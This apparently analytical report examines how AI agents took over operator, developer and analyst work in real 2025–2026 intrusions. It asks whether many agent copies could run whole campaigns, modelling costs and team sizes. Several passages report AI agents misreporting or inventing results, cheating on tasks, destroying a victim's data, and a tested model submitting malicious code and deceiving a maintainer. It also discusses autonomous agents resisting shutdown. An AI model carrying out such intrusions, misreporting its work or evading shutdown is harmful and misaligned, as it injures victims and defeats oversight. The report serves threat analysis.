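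A news report in Central Maine, based on the leaked files, describes thin profits, low pay and an exodus of skilled staff at i-SOON. Employees complained about pay differences, and most had vocational qualifications instead of university degrees. Sales staff reported that customers were unhappy with the quality of the stolen data, which made it hard to collect payment. These problems may have reinforced one another, since a company that can't collect payment will struggle to keep the people who could get better data. The report attributes i-SOON's difficulties partly to China's economic downturn, so they aren't necessarily typical of contractors.

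### How much labor goes into management

No group is known to have recorded the time it spent on coordination, but Conti's staffing allows a rough estimate. The table uses the count of 87 salaried employees and converts part-time work to full-time positions.

| Work | Low estimate | High estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 6 | 15 | Check Point Research describes six key members; the high figure adds team leaders |
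| Recruitment | 7 | 9 | Seven HR staff; the high figure adds interviews by technical staff |
| Disputes, fines and pay problems | 1 | 4 | A guess, since nobody has counted these |
| Total | 14 | 28 | |
| Share of 87 employees | 16% | 32% | |

Black Basta provides a partial check on the Conti estimate. Yoshikawa and colleagues place seven accounts in Black Basta's leadership, including gg. If gg managed full-time and the other six spent a quarter to half of their time managing, management took the equivalent of 2.5 to 4 full-time members, or 12% to 19% of the 21 long-term members. The high end is close to the 17% that 15 managers would represent at Conti.

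The uncertainty is larger than the table suggests. If Conti's seven HR staff served an organization of 350, recruitment took 2% of its labor instead of 8%. Several of the managers also did technical work. But the table leaves out the time that ordinary employees spent writing reports, asking for money and waiting for answers. A range of 10% to 40% is therefore safer for a salaried group of this size. The share was probably lower at The Gentlemen, where one person managed the group alongside several other jobs, although affiliates spend some of their own time finding partners and arguing over how to divide the proceeds. i-SOON also paid salespeople.

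## Which jobs AI agents have taken over in real intrusions

In several real intrusions during 2025 and 2026, AI agents did most of the operator's work and parts of the developer's, the broker's and the analyst's. People usually still chose the targets, provided the servers and collected the money.

News reports call many of these attacks autonomous, a word that can mean anything from retrying a failed command to running a whole attack. Baciu, who thought the timing of retries in the 3AM case pointed to a model, sorts attacks by what the AI contributes. In an AI-generated attack, a model writes the malware, often in bulk. In an AI-assisted attack, human programmers use a model to build the tools faster. In an AI-operated attack, a model chooses and writes the commands during the intrusion, reads the results and adjusts. The model replaces the human operator only in an AI-operated attack, and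 even then a person may have picked the victim, bought the login or decided when to stop.

### Working inside the network

The ransomware group Aurora left an unusually full record of its work with agents. The security company Sophos, which spells the name Aur0ra and calls the group's operators GOLD OGRE, recovered files in late August 2026 from Cursor, a commercial coding assistant that can run AI agents. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the attackers gave the agents logins to victims' remote-access services, a relay to connect through, a target and an objective. The agents then mapped the network and Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of an organization's accounts and computers. They searched shared folders, documents and backups for passwords, and moved from machine to machine with little further input.

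In some networks the agents gained control of the domain, and three of those victims later appeared on Aurora's leak site. People broke into the networks beforehand and deployed the ransomware afterwards. According to ZeroFox's figures, a domain administrator's account typically sells for thousands of dollars more than an ordinary one. If the agents started with ordinary accounts, their work would typically have added thousands of dollars to the value of the access.

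The attackers still oversaw how much risk the agents took. One told an agent to drop an approach that was likely to attract attention and look for a quieter one. Another asked for the victim's backup servers, storage devices and virtual machines, which suggests that a person was already planning the encryption. The group used Anthropic's models almost exclusively at first, then added others from Cursor, xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot. Sophos thought this might be because the group had moved from building tools to carrying out intrusions.

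Two other companies studied what appears to be the same exposed folder, which belonged to an Aurora affiliate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports that Gambit Security found an agent at work against 10 victims between April 8 and May 26, 2026. The agent scanned networks, installed remote-access software and attacked the certificates that victims' systems use to establish identity, but it did not always succeed. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) adds that the agent took over only after receiving credentials or an existing route into the network.

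CloudSEK described a smaller role for the AI, saying the affiliate used Cursor mainly to plan attacks, and only in the last weeks of a record that runs from April to July. The folder may contain both kinds of work. The affiliate gained domain-level or interactive access at 17 organizations, so if Gambit's count of 10 is right, a person probably compromised at least some of the others without an agent.

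An affiliate of The Gentlemen, the ransomware group with very few managers, delegated more of the work to an AI agent. Researchers at Cybernews found the affiliate's exposed server on July 22, 2026, with 3.1 terabytes of data from more than 30 companies. *$4 на компанию. Вымогатели нашли способ масштабировать взлом с помощью ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language summary of their investigation, describes the person's role as close to a dispatcher's. The affiliate supplied a goal and a stolen login, usually for GitLab, where companies keep source code, and then gave instructions in ordinary language. The agent explored the victim's systems, wrote scripts for them, looked for more passwords and copied out the data. It could run several attacks at once. The affiliate threatened to publish the data but did not encrypt anything, so no one had to deploy ransomware.

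According to the server's logs, fees for the AI model came to about $0.40 to $4 per company, not counting servers, the affiliate's time or the stolen login. Even a $5 login, the median price on Genesis Market, would have cost more than the model. If the affiliate paid a broker $500 for access, that would make up more than 99% of the two costs combined. Antipov concludes that access, rather than the number of skilled people, is becoming the main limit on this kind of extortion. These costs support that conclusion, but data from one affiliate's server can't establish it for the whole market.

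### Getting in

Other attackers had agents do the break-in as well. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a campaign that Gambit reconstructed from the attacker's server. The attacker ran three open-source agent programs. One searched for flaws, another tried to exploit them until it succeeded or ran out of time, and a third coordinated the work and helped with the later stages. Between September 10 and 15, 2026, the attacker launched 105 attack projects, and the agents compromised at least 27 companies to some degree, usually getting in within a day. The campaign, which began in July, yielded at least 600,000 unexpired payment cards from two companies and put card-stealing code on five companies' websites.

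The attacker typed 1,951 instructions over 260 sessions, about seven and a half per session. Most were short and either started an attack or suggested a general next step. If the attacker spent two minutes writing each one and checking the result, that would be about 65 hours of work. During nine days in August, the program that searched for flaws ran for a combined 633 hours in 195 hours of clock time, so on average more than three searches ran at once.

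The $25 in Sela's title is the average cost of scanning a company, whether or not the agents got in. It comes from the attacker's own accounts of 101 completed scans, which cost between $3.13 and $79.31 each. At that average, the 105 September projects would have cost about $99 for each of the 27 successes. Gambit estimates that the attacker spent $12,000 to $18,000 on AI models over seven weeks. At Conti's average salary, the same money would have paid four to six people for seven weeks, and they probably could not have attacked hundreds of retailers in that time.

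In JadePuffer, an attack that the security company Sysdig documented in July 2026, an AI agent carried out both the break-in and the extortion. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent used a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It stole credentials for cloud and AI services, reached a production database, encrypted 1,342 configuration items and left a ransom note. When a login failed, the agent diagnosed the problem in 31 seconds.

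Sysdig called this the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had run from end to end, with no human directing it. *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports a narrower view from the security company NCC Group, that people chose the target and set up the infrastructure and the agent did most of the rest. Ransomware businesses depend on being able to restore data for victims who pay, but the agent never saved the decryption key. Vect's file-destroying software had much the same commercial defect, even though people had presumably approved it.

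Google's account of a mass theft of credentials concerns an earlier stage, collecting logins to use or sell. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the attacker first broke into an organization's cloud infrastructure, then assembled a group of agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and prepared written instructions. The agents scanned other organizations and collected thousands of credentials, fixing faults and changing addresses without an operator. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* quotes Google as saying that the planning, building and execution together took less than six hours. That apparently excludes the first break-in, and the quote doesn't cover what anyone did with the credentials.

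SecurityWeek attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, while SiliconANGLE mentions only a suspected financially motivated attacker. If it was TeamPCP, the agents sped up something the group could already do well. Its problem in the spring was having far more credentials than it could use.

CyberStrikeAI, an open-source tool for testing networks by attacking them, divided the work most finely. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes an attacker's server that TrendAI analyzed. In October 2026 the software assigned different tasks to 44 agents, from searching for targets and confirming flaws to stealing data and writing reports. It also produced fake login pages in Japanese. At least 19 organizations, 16 or more of them in Japan, each had a report in the same format and an index of evidence. The platform tested these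 organizations' systems for weaknesses, but that does not confirm that it stole data from each one.

TrendAI also found servers belonging to two other attackers, who relied on AI much less. One personally led the work for 24 days in August and September, using a model to speed up planning and tool development, and stole property and business records from a mapping server that still had its default password. The other, an experienced operator, ran at least six campaigns between January and October and used AI only to develop tools and scripts. TrendAI found no evidence that the three cases were connected. All three count as AI attacks on Japan, but people did most of the work in two of them.

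### Writing malware and exploits

Malware developers handed over testing early, perhaps because it is repetitive and gives a clear result. At Conti, a person had to test malware against security products about every four hours. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker, whom the company found in May 2026, using about a dozen agents inside a customer's network. The agents wrote malware and tested it on separate virtual machines against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. They produced nearly 80 modules and kept every result so that the next attempt could improve on it. The attacker later used the output to steal data and deploy ransomware. Sophos judged that the methods were not new but that the agents had cut weeks of work to days.

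In a separate analysis, Sophos says the agents also evaluated the software's performance and revised it. According to Markovic, Sophos has high confidence that GOLD OGRE used AI for this kind of testing and then gave similar technology to associates for the Aurora attacks. If so, agents did work for both developers and operators, but people still handed the technology from one to the other.

Evidence on exploits is thinner. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that criminals were moving from early experiments to using AI on an industrial scale. Google analyst Larsen (2026) wrote in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* that the company had for the first time identified a criminal using a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI's help. That wording leaves open how much of the exploit a person wrote, so this is at most an AI-assisted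 attack in Baciu's terms.

By November, Google was describing attackers' agents that continuously scan software updates, work out which flaw an update fixes and build an attack on it without human involvement (quoted in Mancini 2026, *Google*). This is easier than finding a zero-day, because the fix shows where the flaw was. It works only against victims who have not installed the update, but there are usually plenty.

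Google also reported that Russian-speaking hackers had used a system called exploit_agent in an attack. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes that attack as fully automated, a label similar to the one JadePuffer had received four months earlier. Mancini reports, however, that Google considers the threat to have reached "Stage 5", in which AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved.

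Otto adds that the tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces. Some criminals can reasonably accept this, because an attacker who spends $25 on each of several hundred retailers loses little when one of them notices. A unit that has maintained an implant for twenty years could lose far more. Noisy agents are therefore a better substitute for a criminal affiliate than for the operators of Snake, although a state unit could still use them where it doesn't mind discovery.

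### Servers, stolen data and money

Infrastructure managers have handed some of their routine work to agents. For example, the agents in Google's six-hour case changed addresses by themselves. People still seem to have obtained the machines in the cases above. Agents also need a lot of computing power, which infrastructure managers now have to supply. The attacker in TrendAI's human-led case targeted AI platforms to get computing power cheaply, and The Hacker News reports that Google has seen attackers take over victims' cloud accounts to run AI models.

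State units have used AI models to do the analyst's work before a break-in. SecurityWeek reports that a Chinese group used them to profile important targets and write messages in the local language, and that the Iranian group APT42 used them to find email addresses and research targets. These groups seem mostly to have used a model as an assistant, with a person requesting each task. Google has seen a Chinese group experimenting with a system that would automate both the break-in and the work that follows.

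Having AI agents read stolen files is a larger change for criminals than for state units, because criminals rarely employed analysts. The Gentlemen affiliate's agent assessed the value of stolen files, compiled dossiers to pressure victims and calculated how much ransom to demand. A language model can read most of the foreign-language documents that such groups used to steal without understanding, so an affiliate can now make more specific threats. It is unknown whether the agent's calculations lead to larger ransoms, and Antipov does not say that the agent conducted the negotiations.

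None of these cases shows an agent laundering the proceeds. Software probably chose some of the routes for the money stolen from Binance, but moving funds between wallets doesn't require a language model, and turning them into cash still depends on exchange accounts and people willing to trade.

The following table sets out who did each job in the cases above:

| Job | What agents did | What people did |
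|---|---|---|
| Exploit developer | Helped with a zero-day exploit, according to Google; built attacks on flaws that updates had already fixed | An unknown share of the zero-day work |
| Malware developer | Wrote and tested nearly 80 modules in the case Sophos found | Directed the project and used the result |
| Access | Broke into online retailers; made the first entry in JadePuffer | Supplied stolen logins in the Aurora and Gentlemen cases |
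| Operator | Explored networks, found passwords and copied data | Set objectives, corrected agents and deployed Aurora's ransomware |
| Infrastructure manager | Changed addresses and fixed faults in the six-hour campaign | Set up the servers and paid for the models |
| Analyst | Valued stolen files and calculated ransoms for a Gentlemen affiliate | Usually chose the victims |
| Launderer | Nothing documented | All of it, with ordinary software |
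| Manager | Divided work among other agents in the retail campaign | Started attacks and decided what to do with access |

The table combines the most that agents did in any one case. No single attack had agents in every row.

### The decisions people kept

In 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and to help work out what ransoms to demand. It also reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had the agent do an estimated 80% to 90% of the work against about 30 targets. People chose the targets and approved the move to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take.

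Some attackers have relaxed this control considerably, as in the retail campaign of 2026. The agents chose each route into a company as they went, so the methods differed from victim to victim. The attacker mostly stepped in afterwards, to choose which results to pursue and to correct details. This saved time, but in at least one case an agent ran a cleanup routine that destroyed the victim's data. The attacker's written instructions had made this possible, so the agent was not solely to blame, but a person watching the commands might have stopped it.

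In the Aurora case, people broke in and deployed the ransomware themselves, though other AI agents have done both jobs. The attackers may not have trusted agents with steps that are hard to undo, or they may already have had methods that worked. Deploying ransomware takes little time compared with exploring a network, so automating it would save less labor, and it would also put the whole ransom at risk.

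### Tests of complete attacks

Controlled tests can show what agents do without help, because the testers know what they supplied. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. More capable models have appeared since, so these scores are probably out of date.

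A long attack requires high reliability at every step. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that finished all 32 in 30% of attempts would succeed at each about 96% of the time. Raising that to 99% would more than double the rate of complete attacks, to about 72%. A small improvement in a model can therefore greatly reduce how often it needs a person's help. However, the imitation network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The test also covered only the work inside a network, so it didn't show whether a model could rent servers or collect a ransom.

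The Institute reported in October 2026 that a test that July went beyond its intended limits when another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted. The incident shows an agent combining technical work with deception of a real person, which none of the 32 steps required. It doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get the model to do, because the model had internet access and the testers had turned off its safeguards against hacking. Supply chain attackers such as TeamPCP also need to get malicious code into software that other people trust.

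### Weighing the evidence

Much of the best evidence exists because attackers were careless. The Aurora affiliate, the Gentlemen affiliate and the attackers in TrendAI's three cases all left servers or folders exposed, revealing instructions and logs that a victim never sees. But attackers who leave their own servers open may be less skilled than others and more dependent on AI. Skilled groups may also use agents and hide them better, so this evidence could overstate or understate how much attackers use AI.

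An agent's own logs are not always reliable either. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic found that Claude had overstated its results and sometimes invented them. In the retail campaign, Gambit checked the agents' claims against stolen data on the attacker's server and malicious code on victims' websites, and substantial parts of the claims proved accurate. Where it couldn't check a claim, Gambit accepted it if the attack logs supported it, and Sela warns that there may be a few errors. The attacker had also deleted 57 of the 105 September projects, so the success rate is uncertain.

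Most of the investigators sell protection against the attacks they describe. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the threat alongside the company's own AI defenses. That gives Google a reason to choose a dramatic title, though it doesn't make the incidents false. Several of the companies make only modest claims about what was new.

Sophos reviewed 86 customer cases that its staff had tagged as involving AI between July 2025 and June 2026. It confirmed 34 of them, or 40%, as hostile activity involving AI, and found four more by other means. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told The Hacker News that one can now assume all attackers use AI in some way. He and Sophos could both be right, because a criminal who asks a chatbot to translate an email leaves nothing in the victim's network for Sophos to find. Sophos's count also ends before most of the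 campaigns described here.

The number of victims is a poor measure of how much agents contribute. NCC Group counted 894 organizations on ransomware leak sites in July 2026, up 22% from June and the highest monthly total of the year to that point. JadePuffer happened that month, but groups can also list more victims when they recruit more affiliates or publish old thefts.

Investigators mostly agree that the methods are familiar. TrendAI wrote that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", which attackers can now try by the thousand. Hultquist said much the same in Google's November statement, and Baciu found nothing new in the 3AM affiliate's tools. According to CyberScoop, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has no product to sell, said in November 2026 that it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents. The agency considered these attacks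 faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

Cheaper attacks can still change who becomes a victim. Suppose one in 200 small companies yields $10,000, so each attempt is worth $50 on average. At Conti's average pay of about $10 an hour, a person could spend at most five hours on each company before the attacks lost money. An agent that costs $25 per company would leave an average profit of $25, and the attacker could run it against hundreds of companies at once. Small organizations that weren't worth an affiliate's time would then face the same methods much more often.

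## Could one AI agent or many copies fill every job?

AI agents have done part of nearly every job in an intrusion campaign, but no known campaign has used them for all the jobs at once. Whether they could fill every job depends on whether a model can do each task, whether several copies (running instances of the same model, with the same trained abilities but separate working memory) can coordinate for months, and whether they can manage without a human partner. Real intrusions have largely shown that models can do the tasks, at least technical work against poorly defended victims. There is much less evidence on whether copies can coordinate for that long or work without people.

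The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has proposed a standard that covers all three. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, describes AI systems that could run whole campaigns at the level of today's top criminal groups. At a minimum, such a system would match ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. It would also have to set up its own infrastructure, find money and computing power, coordinate its copies and survive attempts to shut it down.

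### Do the reasons for specializing apply to copies?

People specialize mainly because skills take time to learn. An American military operator may need a year or more of advanced training and still not be able to write an implant. A developer trains a model once, and every copy then starts with the same ability to write code, read Persian or draft a ransom demand. But a copy has no information about a particular victim's network until it explores the network or reads another copy's notes. Training time is therefore little reason to divide copies into professions, but they may still be divided by victim, because the copy that explored a ministry's network last week is the best one to send back.

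Limited working hours also matter less for agents. It takes 4.2 people to staff one position around the clock all week, but only one agent. The agent still takes one step at a time, so an attacker who wants two things done at once needs two copies.

Secrecy is still a reason to separate jobs, even among AI agents. Conti kept recruits from learning each other's names, which limited what an arrested programmer could reveal. Police could get similar information from an AI agent by seizing its logs. The exposed Aurora and Gentlemen servers contained detailed records of what the agents had done, and a log from an agent that did every job would cover the entire campaign.

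Copies also don't demand a larger share, leave for a rival group or run off with the ransom. This removes much of the coordination cost that Becker and Murphy attributed to shirking and hold-ups. But copies may still report their work inaccurately. *Landmark new METR report*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, quotes METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. 80,000 Hours attributes this to training that rewards models for convincing people they have solved a problem. A copy that manages others would therefore have to check their work, as Conti's managers did, but it might share their tendency to cheat.

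### Why copies might still divide the work

A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, and weeks inside a large network produce far more than that. Splitting the network among several copies lets each concentrate on one part. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) supports dividing work for this reason, but not a general preference for teams. Across three model families and five team designs, a single agent matched or beat teams that did the same amount of reasoning, unless its ability to use the text it was given had been degraded enough. If this pattern holds, this reason for dividing work will weaken as models get better at using long records.

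Running many copies in parallel saves time, which matters when stolen access may soon stop working. If each set took a minute to check, 500 copies could check TeamPCP's 500,000 sets of credentials in about 17 hours.

An attacker may also use a cheaper model for routine work. Suppose a campaign takes 1,000 hours of agent time, 900 of them routine. A strong model that costs $10 an hour would cost $10,000 in total. Using a $1-an-hour model for the routine work would cut the total to $1,900, and the attacker would save money as long as the cheaper model's mistakes cost less than $8,100. The agents would then run on different models, and their differences in skill would again be a reason to specialize.

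Finally, an attacker can restrict what each copy may do. In the retail campaign, an agent destroyed a victim's data, which it couldn't have done if it had been allowed to read files but not delete them. Companies use the same principle when one employee requests a payment and another approves it. But a copy that finds a problem it lacks permission to deal with has to hand it off.

### The best team size without training costs

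In the earlier example, output per worker before coordination costs was B(n) = 100√n, because people with fewer tasks could learn each one better. Now suppose an agent is already as good at every task as a member of the nine-person team. B(n) is then 300 for any number of copies. The coordination cost stays at C(n) = 25(n − 1):

| Copies, n | Gain, B(n) | Coordination cost, C(n) | Net output per copy | Net output of the team |
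|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 300 | 25 | 275 | 550 |
| 4 | 300 | 75 | 225 | 900 |
| 6 | 300 | 125 | 175 | 1,050 |
| 9 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 900 |

Output per copy is highest for an agent working alone. Output per worker is a sensible measure for people, who have to live on their share. An attacker who can start more copies at will may care more about what the whole team achieves before a deadline, which is

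n[B(n) − C(n)].

The team's total output is highest with six or seven copies, even though each achieves much less than a lone agent would. Computing costs lower the best number of copies. The nth copy adds 300 − 50(n − 1) to the total, so if each copy costs 120 to run, a fourth is worth adding because it contributes 150, but a fifth is not because it contributes only 100. Easier coordination raises the best number. With C(n) = 5(n − 1), the team's output peaks at 30 or 31 copies.

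Free training therefore removes the reason to have separate professions, but not the reason to have many workers. How many copies are useful depends mostly on how quickly the effort of coordinating them rises as their number grows, which researchers have begun to measure.

### Which tasks gain from more agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. In one design, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the others, a coordinating agent assigned the work, the agents talked directly to one another, or both happened. The researchers kept the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. The changes below are relative to a single agent's average success rate, so the 81% gain in financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

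| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Using a team of agents instead of one helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and the average effect was close to zero. Teams did better at financial analysis because one agent could read regulatory news while others studied company filings and operations. They did worse in Minecraft, where a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns. A team gave the lookup to one agent, an unnecessary inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, and spent much of its budget on messages between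 them.

Some of the work in an intrusion campaign, such as scanning hundreds of retailers or reading 50,000 stolen emails, divides easily, like the financial analysis. Moving through one network is more like Minecraft, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. On this evidence, many copies are better suited to the analyst's job and the search for ways in than to the operator's job.

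Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent alone succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this holds generally, better models will need teams for fewer tasks. But their statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in results, and no team had more than four agents. They tested each combination on only 20 command-line tasks, a category that includes security work and is the closest in the study to an operator's job. The AI models they tested were also older than those used in the attacks of late 2026.

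Mistakes spread more when nobody checked the work. Agents working separately scored 17.2 on a measure of the extra work caused by coordination failures, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator and 1 for a single agent. The difference in outcomes was much smaller, with teams failing only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did.

Many other studies gave teams an unfair advantage by letting them use more computing power. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat one attempt by a single model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could make several attempts and combine the answers, such as by majority vote. In one study, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average, five debating agents were right 71.5% of the time, and a vote among five separate answers was right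 74.7% of the time. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that a team with a planner, a worker and a critic only tied with one agent, even when the team had two to three times the computing power.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that messages can't add information if every agent has already seen the same evidence, although the extra thinking may still help. Copies in different parts of a victim's network see different evidence, so their messages can add information. Ten copies that debate the same log file probably do little better than ten copies that read it separately and vote.

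To find the best team size, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, gave eight web development tasks to teams of 1 to 32 agents and counted tokens, the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for. Tokens per agent fell until teams had about eight members, then rose. They treated about eight as the most efficient size, but total token use kept rising with the number of agents. An attacker pays for the total, so one agent was still cheapest. The token count doesn't show whether larger teams wrote better software.

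### A thousand copies for six hours

More copies can still be worthwhile when time is short. In *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), agents had six hours to rebuild large existing programs from scratch without internet access. They had no coordinator. Each agent picked a task, announced it to the others, tested its work and merged it into a shared project. On the benchmark's five hardest programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with 8, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128.

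Zhan and colleagues used up to 1,024 agents for one of the programs, the document converter pandoc. The score was 33.9% with one agent, 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024, so the last eightfold increase added only about four percentage points. Running 1,024 agents for six hours also takes as much total agent time as running one for 256 days, but the single agent got only six hours. The experiment therefore shows what more copies can achieve by a deadline, not whether a team uses computing power better than one agent would.

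The agents specialized even though their instructions were identical apart from an ID number. With 128 agents, they began choosing reviewers with relevant experience. With 1,024, several worked as integrators, combining other agents' contributions, and agents with experience in one technical area could take over when another's attempt failed. The copies had equal skills, so these roles must have come from what each had already worked on. Copies in an intrusion campaign might divide up networks in the same way. But these examples come from the agents' logs and don't establish how much the roles improved the scores.

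### Hand-offs and shared limits

Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, identified 14 types of failure in records from seven systems. The April 2025 version used more than 200 records. The collection later grew to 1,642, with a language model labeling the failures, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). The types fall into three groups: poor system design, such as unclear roles; misunderstandings between agents; and inadequate checks of the finished work. Human annotators agreed closely when applying the categories, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Failures of agent teams often resemble those of human teams but can be more common, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). Conti had similar trouble when it forgot to renew a domain.

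In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), most models scored around 6% overall. They did comparatively well when one agent could start a job and another had time to finish it. On long construction projects that required agents to act together, every language model but one scored 2% or less, and the exception scored 7%. The broker's hand-off to an operator is the easier kind of cooperation, so it might make sense for copies of an agent to divide work roughly where criminal markets already do.

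Copies can also use up something they share. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes simulations in which agents fish from a common stock. Larger groups overfished more, and every standard method had nearly collapsed by 50 agents. A new method, in which each agent divides the sustainable catch by the number of agents present, worked steadily with up to 20 agents and lasted for more than half the simulation with 50. Copies in one victim's network similarly share the risk of discovery, so a risk that looks worthwhile to one copy may not be worthwhile once all the others take similar risks.

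None of these experiments lasted for months. Over a period that long, a victim would replace machines and passwords, and the copies' notes would go out of date at different rates. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents' understanding of a shared environment overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions. Ee and colleagues warn that copies working for the same attacker could interfere with one another, and they consider prevention an open question. State units employ planners and targeteers partly to avoid the same problem.

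### What copies save and how they fail together

The clearest saving is payroll. Conti budgeted an average of $1,806 a month per person, so the 4.2 people needed to fill one seat around the clock would have cost about $7,600 a month. An agent that did the same work nonstop would be cheaper if it cost less than about $10 an hour to run. The attacker would also avoid recruiting, fines and pay disputes, but would have to pay for computing. That bill can grow quickly because each extra copy adds to it whether or not it finds anything.

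Copies of an AI agent can pass on skills almost immediately. If one copy works out how to solve a problem, it can write down the method for all the others, and the attacker can replace that copy without losing anything it recorded. A human team can lose skills when a member leaves. The 360 Vulcan team, for example, reported far fewer new flaws after Yuki Chen left.

Relying on copies of one model also creates a single point of failure. If the company that hosts the model closes the attacker's accounts, every copy stops at once, whereas Conti could fire many people and keep operating. No provider can switch off a model that the attacker has downloaded, but running one requires powerful hardware. Ee and colleagues put large downloadable models at roughly 150 to 800 gigabytes, about 100,000 times the size of even large malware. The machines that run them also have a physical location that authorities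 can try to find.

Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often copies of a small model got the same questions wrong. If ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors, then N agents are worth

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.70, ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. More copies hardly helped, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.43. Accuracy stayed roughly level from 5 agents to 40.

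For an attacker, this makes a second opinion less useful. Suppose each of ten operators has a 20% chance of mistaking a decoy for a real server. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are fooled is about one in ten million. If they always make the same mistake, the chance is still 20%. A defender who finds a trick that works on one copy could also use it on the rest.

In Begin and colleagues' tests, mixing models lowered the correlation to 0.40, making ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, also reduced shared errors without lowering accuracy. This is another reason for copies to divide up roles, even when they have the same skills. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, so buying from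 several providers may not help much.

These correlations may partly reflect how hard the questions were. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong without influencing each other or sharing any particular flaw. Similarly, ten human operators might all miss a very good decoy. The tests also used questions with two possible answers rather than intrusions, so the figure of 1.4 doesn't measure the value of ten AI operators.

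In a long campaign, goals may also drift as agents summarize old instructions to save space. If each summary has a 99% chance of preserving a rule such as "leave hospitals alone", the rule has a 37% chance of surviving 100 summaries. Agents can avoid this error by rereading the original instructions. Ee and colleagues also worry that defenders or rivals could redirect an agent, and that small errors could build up as many agents interact. They note that drift could make a runaway system either more or less dangerous.

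### Jobs that need a person

Some jobs depend on who does them as well as on skill. Banks and most large exchanges want customers to have a legal identity. U.S. rules require banks to verify the identity of a "person", which, as Ee and colleagues point out, does not include an AI system. They also cite tests from 2025 in which agents could navigate cloud providers' services but failed every identity check. Newer models may do better, and criminals already use stolen identities, as AudiA6's 6,000 records show. But an agent can't be the rightful holder of any of these identities, so its accounts could still be closed.

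Other jobs require someone to be physically present, such as collecting cash, installing computers or meeting a supplier who won't do business by phone. According to a report that Ee and colleagues cite, North Koreans used AI tools to help them get remote jobs at more than 320 companies and had Claude do most of the work. They still needed people in the United States to look after the laptops that made them appear to be there.

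Reputation is less of an obstacle. A forum alias doesn't have to belong to a human, and an agent could build up sales and reviews as any new broker does. Several copies could share one alias and answer customers at any hour. But if one copy cheated a buyer, it would damage the reputation they all share, and a new alias would have to start without a record.

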